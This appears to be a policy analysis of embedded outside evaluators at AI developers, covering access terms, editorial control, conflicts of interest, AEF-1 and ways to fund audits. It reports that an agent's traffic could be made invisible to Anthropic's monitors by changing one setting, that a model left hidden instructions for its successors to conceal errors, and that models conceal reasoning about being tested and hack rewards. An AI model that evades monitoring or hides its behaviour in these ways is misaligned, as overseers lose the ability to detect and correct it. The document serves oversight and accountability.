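METR itself also had a continuing interest in Anthropic's goodwill. Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). METR later reached an agreement with OpenAI too. METR could have dealt with the job talks by taking one evaluator off the assessment, but it would still have had its own reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

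## Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside reviewers work inside their companies much as employees do, which researchers call an embedded assessment. About a month later, METR's six staff got their access at Anthropic. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups, but these give the groups much less access than employees have.

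### What the chief executives promised

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went first, in a 12 September essay that called for slower AI development. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators so that outsiders could verify whether it followed its own safety practices. As Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal, evaluators would have ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact information that was legally privileged, confidential to someone else, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but it could not redact a finding just because it looked bad. According to Reuters, Amodei also said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control".

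Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the same day, and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedded evaluators.

"Employee-like" access can mean many things, since developers keep many secrets from their own staff. In October, METR offered a more precise version, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under it, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

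The promises mattered because outsiders had mostly tested models that were almost ready for release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research argued that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. There is good evidence that misbehaviour can appear during training and then become hard to detect. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which explicit reasoning about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of RL. They also cite Apollo's finding that a model can learn to leave such reasoning unstated or phrase it innocently, so a tester who sees only the finished model may find nothing.

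METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March and found flaws in how the company monitors AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, and Anthropic's monitors then ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's systems. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

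### The argument over who edits the reports

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. That was more control than their chief executives had promised to keep. Three days later, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until the two sides had built a working relationship. This gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable, since they earn the freedom to publish by first writing reports that Anthropic approves.

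OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. That would improve on its terms in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Reuters also saw a contract of the kind developers already use with some evaluators, which bars them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, redacting a report becomes closer to approving it. Another person with experience of these negotiations pointed out that the facts that show how risky a model is are often those the developer regards as its most valuable secrets.

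The companies also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers may protect secrets, but employees will probably say less when they are present. The ban would strain small organisations. If the six METR staff with access at Anthropic could not also work at OpenAI, METR would have 19 of its 25 technical staff left for every other developer and all its other projects.

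Charnock and colleagues think that strict cooling-off periods could make evaluators less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to go straight to a rival. But California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all based there. A cooling-off period may therefore need to be required by law, as it is for senior US bank examiners.

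Developers had few outside rules to follow in these talks. In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord, which included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page text did not explain how such reviews should work. Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions that month in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

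### Anthropic's first assessor

In September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. The two sides had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture's share alone, at $200 million a year, would be more than twice the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. With that much money, a company could hire many of the people nonprofits and governments struggle to recruit.

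Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses, a condition Accenture does not meet. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could afford to lose the assessment fee, but it would have more to lose if an alarming report put its clients off Anthropic's models.

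Anthropic could also argue that Faculty is a new evaluator, in which case Anthropic would reserve the right to approve Faculty's reports. Faculty, the assessor with the largest commercial tie to Anthropic, would then have the least freedom to publish. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Readers will find Faculty's reports harder to trust if Anthropic approves them.

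Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and in October it gave METR's staff their access. METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, published in November, included METR's own conclusions but left out most of the evidence. Work on it began a month before Amodei's promise, so METR's later reports will be a better test of whether he keeps it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

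OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had just sued the company over what he described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table describes the four assessors' work.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Relevant code and training data, RL results with the models' reasoning and rewards, and checkpoints |
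| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Samples of that run's checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems, which it studies with its own software |

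METR's assessment comes closest to a review of a frontier training run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and choose its next searches and experiments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which includes a preliminary plan for METR to test the company's monitoring system as well. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

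Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can refute a claim with one clear counterexample, which makes this method useful. The method also gives OpenAI some influence over the result, since Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods the two have agreed on.

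UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an earlier OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that told future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo would need to work out whether something in the training rewarded this, so access to the rewards matters as much as access to the model.

Transluce will check how well OpenAI's tests work. A developer's tests can miss a great deal. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which seeks rewards at the expense of following its instructions. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in it, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

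Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. That seems right, and there is nothing wrong with it, but it makes Goodfire closer to a supplier than a reviewer.

These exercises are much larger than the earlier ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months, or about 500 working days in total. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had 18 working days between them. Transluce's pilot is shorter, lasting six weeks from early December, including the Christmas holidays.

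### Recommended terms and signed terms

Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments, which appeared before OpenAI signed its agreements, lists in detail the terms such agreements should include. Most of the contributors work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They see their recommendations as a starting point and expect assessors to gain more access and influence later. The table compares some of the terms they recommend with those of the two assessors who have described their agreements in the most detail.

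| Term | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Four months | Six weeks, with a more complete assessment intended in early 2027 |
| Requests for more access | Granted unless the developer gives a specific reason | OpenAI may refuse because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property | OpenAI decides |
| Contact with staff | Interviews, meetings and internal messaging | Employees whom OpenAI has selected; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
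| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | Two | One, covering only released models |
| Redaction | Narrow, and never because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's agreements match the paper most closely on redaction. Both assessors can say publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to present a weak assessment as a strong one. They do less to help readers judge whether a model is safe, because learning that OpenAI refused a request doesn't answer that question.

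The restriction on unreleased models is the most serious departure. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about that model. Under terms like these, the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack could have said almost nothing in public about the internal model that ran most of the agents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with power over the company will read them.

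Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar process and name the same committee as a suitable place to take serious concerns. They would eventually like the most serious unresolved cases to go to a government body as well, but acknowledge that developers may resist this while assessments are voluntary.

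Their paper also recommends that developers promise not to sue evaluators over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and that confidentiality terms include exceptions to preserve evaluators' rights as whistleblowers. Neither protection appears in Transluce's published summary of its terms, though the contract itself may contain them. An evaluator who discovers something alarming about an internal-only model would need to know what the law allows her to reveal, and to whom.

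OpenAI has its own legal reasons to limit what assessors write down. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. Charnock and colleagues use this case to show that an evaluator's records could also end up in court. California is suing OpenAI over loss of control, so the company's lawyers would naturally worry about a frank report on how its models escape control. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to notify the developer of any legal demand for their records, where the law permits, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

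### Conversations with employees

Apollo's rules on publishing what it learns from employees are unusually strict. It can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, provided it had access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's account.

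The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and an assessor shouldn't publish gossip. But a journalist or an accident investigator would deal with that risk by finding a second witness. Apollo may struggle to do this because it can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before going further, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee afraid to raise a concern with management would have little reason to go to Apollo instead. At US nuclear plants, by contrast, employees can take concerns directly to the resident inspectors.

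Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She pointed out that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the staff messaging system. Employees help assessors, she said, because "they tell you what you're missing."

Any company would find it difficult to give outside assessors access to its Slack. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should have access to internal messaging, but accept that these channels mix safety discussions with personal information and business plans. Staff who knew that outsiders were reading might also move their franker conversations elsewhere. OpenAI could still give assessors the channels where staff discuss safety incidents and the monitoring system, which would cover most of what they need.

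### Is this what Altman promised?

When Transluce announced its agreement, it said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and described the pilot as a first step. Apollo called its own agreement an ambitious first step. Neither assessor has claimed that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could approve the members of many of the research teams, choose whom they spoke to, and set different terms for each assessor. According to Mowshowitz, former safety researchers at OpenAI found the conditions unacceptable. He praised the choice of assessors and was glad the assessments were happening, but noted that OpenAI had linked them to the White House Accord rather than to Altman's earlier promise. The accord would be easier to satisfy because it requires only some independent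 evaluation and leaves the details to the companies.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the program, saying assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list.

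The lack of standards is a good explanation for starting with short pilots, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to choose which employees assessors can talk to. OpenAI had promised access like an employee's, and employees can normally talk to one another. Its better argument is that it has to protect its secrets, and assessors would still learn a lot under the present terms. METR will examine an actual frontier RL run, which few outsiders have done. If METR finds a serious problem and OpenAI lets it publish the evidence, the narrow scope will matter less.

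EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that limits on Apollo's access might leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect this. Researchers at Nightingale shared that doubt. Four months of work could therefore end without an answer to its main question. It is unclear whether the article referred to new limits or to those Apollo had described in November.

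### Assessors with other business

Goodfire is the clearest example of how entangled this small market has become. Anthropic invested in the start-up's $50 million funding round in 2025, so Goodfire will study the inside of OpenAI's models while one of OpenAI's main rivals owns part of it. Anthropic's stake doesn't entitle it to see what Goodfire learns, and confidentiality terms would normally forbid Goodfire from sharing it. But the stake gives OpenAI a reason unrelated to safety to limit Goodfire's access, and Anthropic stands to gain if the work for OpenAI makes Goodfire more valuable.

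OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by the technology news site The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it believed it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a start-up has little to gain from embarrassing a possible buyer or a large customer. Goodfire's ties to the two developers give it competing interests, but these don't cancel out, because a shareholder in one developer and a supplier to another could have good commercial reasons to avoid harsh findings about either.

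Apollo has a smaller version of the problem. It offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which the companies it assesses, or their customers, could buy. It has also worked with OpenAI on research into scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, and has tested OpenAI's methods for preventing it. That experience makes Apollo one of the best-qualified groups for the job, but Apollo may be judging methods it helped to develop or test. Someone who had no part in the earlier work should check Apollo's findings on those methods.

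Transluce, a nonprofit, is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. It will describe its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. This tie is minor because the standard mainly requires disclosure, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the standard is strict enough when the same few people write it and carry out the assessments.

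OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose their conflicts of interest. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI also screens proposed staff for conflicts, security and confidentiality. It has an obvious reason to look for ties to Anthropic or Google. It has much less reason to object to an assessor who would like to work for OpenAI, although that tie is the most likely to produce a lenient report. METR faced this problem at Anthropic, when one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. Someone other than the developer should do the screening, and the assessor's own board could do it cheaply.

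Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before evaluators join a company they have assessed, and rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to one developer's staff, but include neither in their minimum terms. Instead, they ask evaluators to disclose and manage conflicts of interest, keep editorial control, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the findings. They think banning anyone with past links to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the relevant expertise.

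Their minimum would probably exclude Accenture from assessing Anthropic. It would also exclude Goodfire from assessing OpenAI if its work there counts as a significant commercial tie. METR and Transluce would pass, since neither takes the developers' money. But both need the developers' permission to do the work, and neither could easily replace an expert who had to wait a year between jobs.

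## Standards and laws on who counts as an independent auditor

Evaluators themselves wrote the most detailed test of independence now in use for AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it as AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Lawmakers have been less specific. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the clause that creates this duty doesn't define who qualifies.

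### What AEF-1 forbids and what evaluators need only disclose

Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Both organisations have since signed agreements to work inside OpenAI, so the people who helped write the standard are among the first who have to meet it.

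AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, and much of it concerns the evaluator's working conditions. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

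Section 2.2 rules out organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the "system provider" (here, the developer under review). Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts and provides a checklist of questions, including whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously work[s] for the system provider or its direct competitors".

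AEF-1 forbids only one of these ties, control by the developer. A "yes" to the employment question must be disclosed, but whether the person stays on the team depends on the evaluator's own policy, and these policies vary considerably.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating its systems. The rule covers board members as well as staff, and counts the interests of a spouse, an unmarried partner or a dependant. But Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees. In 2025, unrestricted gifts from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. METR refuses such donations. Transluce designed its policy to fit AEF-1, and METR fills in the AEF-1 checklist, so the standard evidently allows both approaches.

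Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but they show that an evaluator working inside OpenAI got almost a third of a recent year's income from employees of OpenAI's main rival. The policy also counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Neither percentage would include a gift from a co-founder who had resigned a few months earlier but still held billions of dollars in shares.

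### The letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), six days after Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. The letter is stricter than AEF-1 about ownership. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them. The evaluator should also refuse any payment that depends on its findings.

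"Them" could mean either the developer under review or all frontier companies. The broader meaning could also exclude an evaluator that sells a monitoring product to one developer and assesses another.

The letter's main condition on competence is that developers embed several organisations, each with deep technical expertise in its area, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff. Those disagreements would help a review panel see which findings depend on judgement.

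Evaluators would also get prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board. Developers could redact reports only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in areas such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The intellectual property exception is large, and Anthropic could have used it to justify its redactions to METR's November report.

The letter asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators, including through lawsuits, and asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It has no matching protection for employees who talk to evaluators, a gap that soon mattered. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had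 communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said his former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and evaluators who work inside a company learn much less from frightened staff.

The table compares the two documents with Transluce's own rules.

| Tie | AEF-1 | September letter | Transluce's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under review controls the evaluator | Forbidden | Forbidden | No funding that brings editorial control |
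| A rival developer controls the evaluator | Must disclose the rival's stake | Forbidden | Must disclose funding from close competitors |
| An evaluator works for the developer now | Must disclose | Disclose and mitigate | Must stand aside |
| An evaluator left the developer recently or is discussing a job there | No specific question | Disclose and mitigate | Must report potential conflicts; may have to stand aside |

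Signatories include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also people from Transluce, METR and FAR AI, whose organisations could expect to get embedded work. They signed in a personal capacity. The letter fairly describes its own list as incomplete and AEF-1 as one example of the terms needed.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms and the text of AEF-1

In November 2026 Bak-Coleman mapped the Forum members' ties to AI companies and their investors. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In December he wrote that AEF-1 is full of loopholes.

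The employment question covers only people who work for a developer during the evaluation. It misses someone who resigned from a developer a month earlier, finished a consulting contract with one a year earlier, or has a job offer from one. Examples include a METR evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic; Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI; and Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

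However, section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant potential conflicts, and METR did disclose the job talks. A conscientious evaluator would report a recent job under that duty, but a less conscientious one could leave it out and still answer every specific question truthfully. The wording should change, because a standard is mostly needed for less conscientious evaluators.

Bak-Coleman would borrow the remedy from scientific publishing. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper, but it doesn't refuse to publish authors who have them. A similar disclosure rule would be easy to add to AEF-1. Banning anyone who has worked for a developer in the past four years would be a serious mistake, because it would exclude almost everyone with up-to-date knowledge of frontier training.

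Section 2.2 of AEF-1 names only the system provider as a party that may not control the evaluator, so OpenAI could control the evaluator that assesses Anthropic as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, though nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over it. The Forum's letter closes this gap for embedded evaluators, which suggests that the Forum could close it in AEF-1 too.

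The conflict-of-interest rule that American heart associations use for treatment guidelines is more useful as a model for a review panel than for an evaluator. Under that rule, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. A panel on frontier training could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain what an odd result at a checkpoint usually means, but not let her vote.

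His complaint about families is weaker. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, runs his organisation on money from their father's charity, and accepts a job from the sister halfway through the evaluation. The father has also invested in the developer. None of the checklist's questions would reveal any of this. Among family members, AEF-1 mentions only the shares of spouses, equivalent partners and dependants, but US criminal law on conflicts of interest doesn't automatically count a sibling's shares either. The criminal law is clearly stricter about business partners and prospective employers. AEF-1's omission of prospective employers is the one most likely to matter, because evaluators and developers hire from the same few hundred people.

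AEF-1 has a gap around donors' investments. A philanthropist who owns shares in Anthropic isn't a system provider, a competitor or a member of staff, so AEF-1 doesn't require the evaluator to find out what the donor owns. Refusing money from all such donors would leave evaluators with few sources of income other than governments and developers. It would cost evaluators less to ask every large donor about investments in AI and publish the names of those who decline to answer.

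He also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. A checklist for one evaluation can't measure the pressure created by wanting the next one. Adan and colleagues argue that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed, and they treat the ability to keep evaluating over time as a separate condition of independence. The letter's ban on retaliation helps only a little, because a developer that doesn't renew an agreement can always give another reason.

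METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a different test. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. This would cover a sister's shares, a job offer or a donor's investments without a separate rule for each. Its weakness is that METR itself judges how the outsider would react.

Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole Forum, and asks how people would react if an oil company's investors funded the groups that checked its safety. Many would be suspicious. But his map of ties does little to show which ones matter. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, then worked at a university research centre and for a philanthropic organisation. It is hard to see which developer those jobs would make him favour.

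Some of these ties could also bias an evaluator towards alarm, since much of the philanthropic money comes from people worried that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. Even an evaluator that sells its shares can't easily prove that it has no prior opinion about the risk of catastrophe.

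### Illinois, California and the EU

Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to "retain a third party" once a year to check independently that they have complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to Charnock and colleagues. That section requires developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

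This duty is legally binding, unlike anything in AEF-1, but it is narrow. The auditor checks compliance with the section, so an auditor could pass a developer that has published and followed a mediocre framework. "Retain" means that the developer picks the auditor and signs the contract. The quoted duty sets no qualifications for auditors and no waiting period for those who used to work for the developer. A state official challenging a weak choice of auditor would have to argue about what "independent" means, and might well rely on AEF-1 because little else is available.

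Two California bills aimed to regulate auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general would have weighed the qualifications of an applicant's staff and its independence from the AI industry. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's organisation, backed the bill.

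The bill's legal protection gives developers a strong reason to volunteer for review, but it is also the bill's most worrying feature. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A developer's lawyers will want a lenient certificate if it gives the same defence in court as a strict one.

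AB 1405, a more modest bill also from 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment doesn't make auditors competent, but the state needs to know who they are before it can ban the bad ones.

The EU has made more progress on competence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be.

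None of these rules measures how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this purpose, from a system audit over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They argue that publishing more information can't replace audits, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A law could use their scale, for instance by requiring the lowest level now and the next one after two years. Brundage runs an institute that promotes auditing, so he is hardly neutral about whether audits should expand, but his scale makes the auditors' job harder.

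### What the White House Accord leaves open

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. Their pledge on outside review, as NPR reported it, requires only an independent "auditor or evaluator".

Because of the "or" in that phrase, a company can keep its promise by using only an evaluator or only an auditor, and could choose whichever is less likely to embarrass it. An evaluator can test a model without checking whether the developer follows its own rules, and an auditor can check compliance with those rules without testing the model. CNBC's other open questions are how evaluators should be funded, how much access they will have, and whom they will report to.

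No court could enforce the Accord, but it may make some kind of outside review normal for companies that had never promised any, which would have some value.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". There are four main ways to fund audits, and each makes the auditor depend on a different party.

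#### Developers pay their own auditor

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, and AI developers can pay their auditors in the same way. The money is available immediately, and developers can offer salaries that attract people who understand frontier training, which nonprofits and governments often can't. An auditor with many clients may also be strict with each one to protect its reputation.

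An auditor's independence is weaker when the client can choose, pay and replace it. Good experimental evidence of this problem comes from India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The experiment gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean, and the factories then polluted less.

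The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid and how much from repeating their measurements. Repeating measurements would be hard to do for AI. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of a training run. If the improvement in Gujarat came mainly from checking the auditors' readings, changing who pays would help AI auditing less than it helped there.

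#### The state licenses verifiers and developers pay them

Under this arrangement, which SB 813 resembled, an auditor that goes easy on a client risks losing its licence and its whole business. Competing verifiers could also try new methods faster than a government agency. The state would need a small expert staff to supervise them instead of a large one to do the audits.

But if developers choose among the licensed verifiers, competition can favour the most lenient. Suppose one verifier objects to one training run in five and another to one in fifty. A developer in a race will hire the second, and the first will have to relax its standards or close. To notice that the second verifier's standards were too low, the state would need some of the same scarce expertise the system was meant to save, a problem the FAA had with Boeing.

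*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. It also recommends that verifiers be allowed to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. The second recommendation deserves more attention. If Apollo's pilot at OpenAI ended with that finding, the result would have consequences for OpenAI instead of being treated as Apollo's failure.

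#### Developers pay into a common fund

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that all the frontier companies would contribute to. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety association, would start it by convening its founding members and providing the first money. According to the proposal, philanthropy has helped fill the gap but is too unpredictable to support many evaluators.

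With a fund, an evaluator's payment would not depend on a particular report. An evaluator that embarrassed Google would still get its grant, because the fund, not Google, would pay it. This is probably the best of the four answers for nonprofits such as METR and Transluce, which could then afford to turn down donations from people with shares in the industry.

However, developers also have interests in common, and a fund run by their association might favor evaluators who are lenient with all of them. Whoever awards the grants should not work for a contributor. A voluntary fund can also shrink after a bad year for the industry's reputation, when it would be needed most. Nuclear plants can't cut their regulator's funding this way, because the law requires them to pay its fees. Contributions to an AI fund would need to be mandatory too, and even then each developer would decide which evaluators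 get access.

#### Insurers check the developers they cover

Unlike the other auditors, an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a client. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million, and its inspectors decide that weak monitoring has raised the yearly chance of a full payout from 1% to 3%. The insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $15 million, so it should raise the premium by at least $10 million or demand better monitoring. The higher premium charges the developer for its carelessness, and nobody has to agree on a definition of independence. UL, the American product-testing organisation, is a respectable precedent, having begun in the 1890s with money from fire insurers worried about electrical wiring.

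Fire insurers could learn from many past fires, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate that 1%, so the insurer's figure would rest on the same expert opinions a review panel would use. Insurers also care only about losses they would have to pay. If an escaped model caused $20 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would lose $500 million and would have little reason to spend money preventing the other 97.5% of the damage. Damage on the scale that worries many safety researchers would leave no functioning insurer to pay a claim.

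Insurers would also draw on the same small group of experts as everyone else. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, signed the Forum's letter. According to Bak-Coleman, he sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. An AI insurer needs that kind of experience, but if it based its premiums on METR's tests, it would be relying on an organisation that one of its founders helps to govern.

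## Staffing a panel for one frontier training run: a worked example

There is no good count of the people outside the developers who know frontier training from experience, but a published count of engineers' CVs and some assumptions allow a rough estimate. A well-informed reader could reasonably halve or double most of those assumptions. Under strict conflict-of-interest rules, the estimate leaves between one and 54 people for the four seats that are hardest to fill on a panel of twelve.

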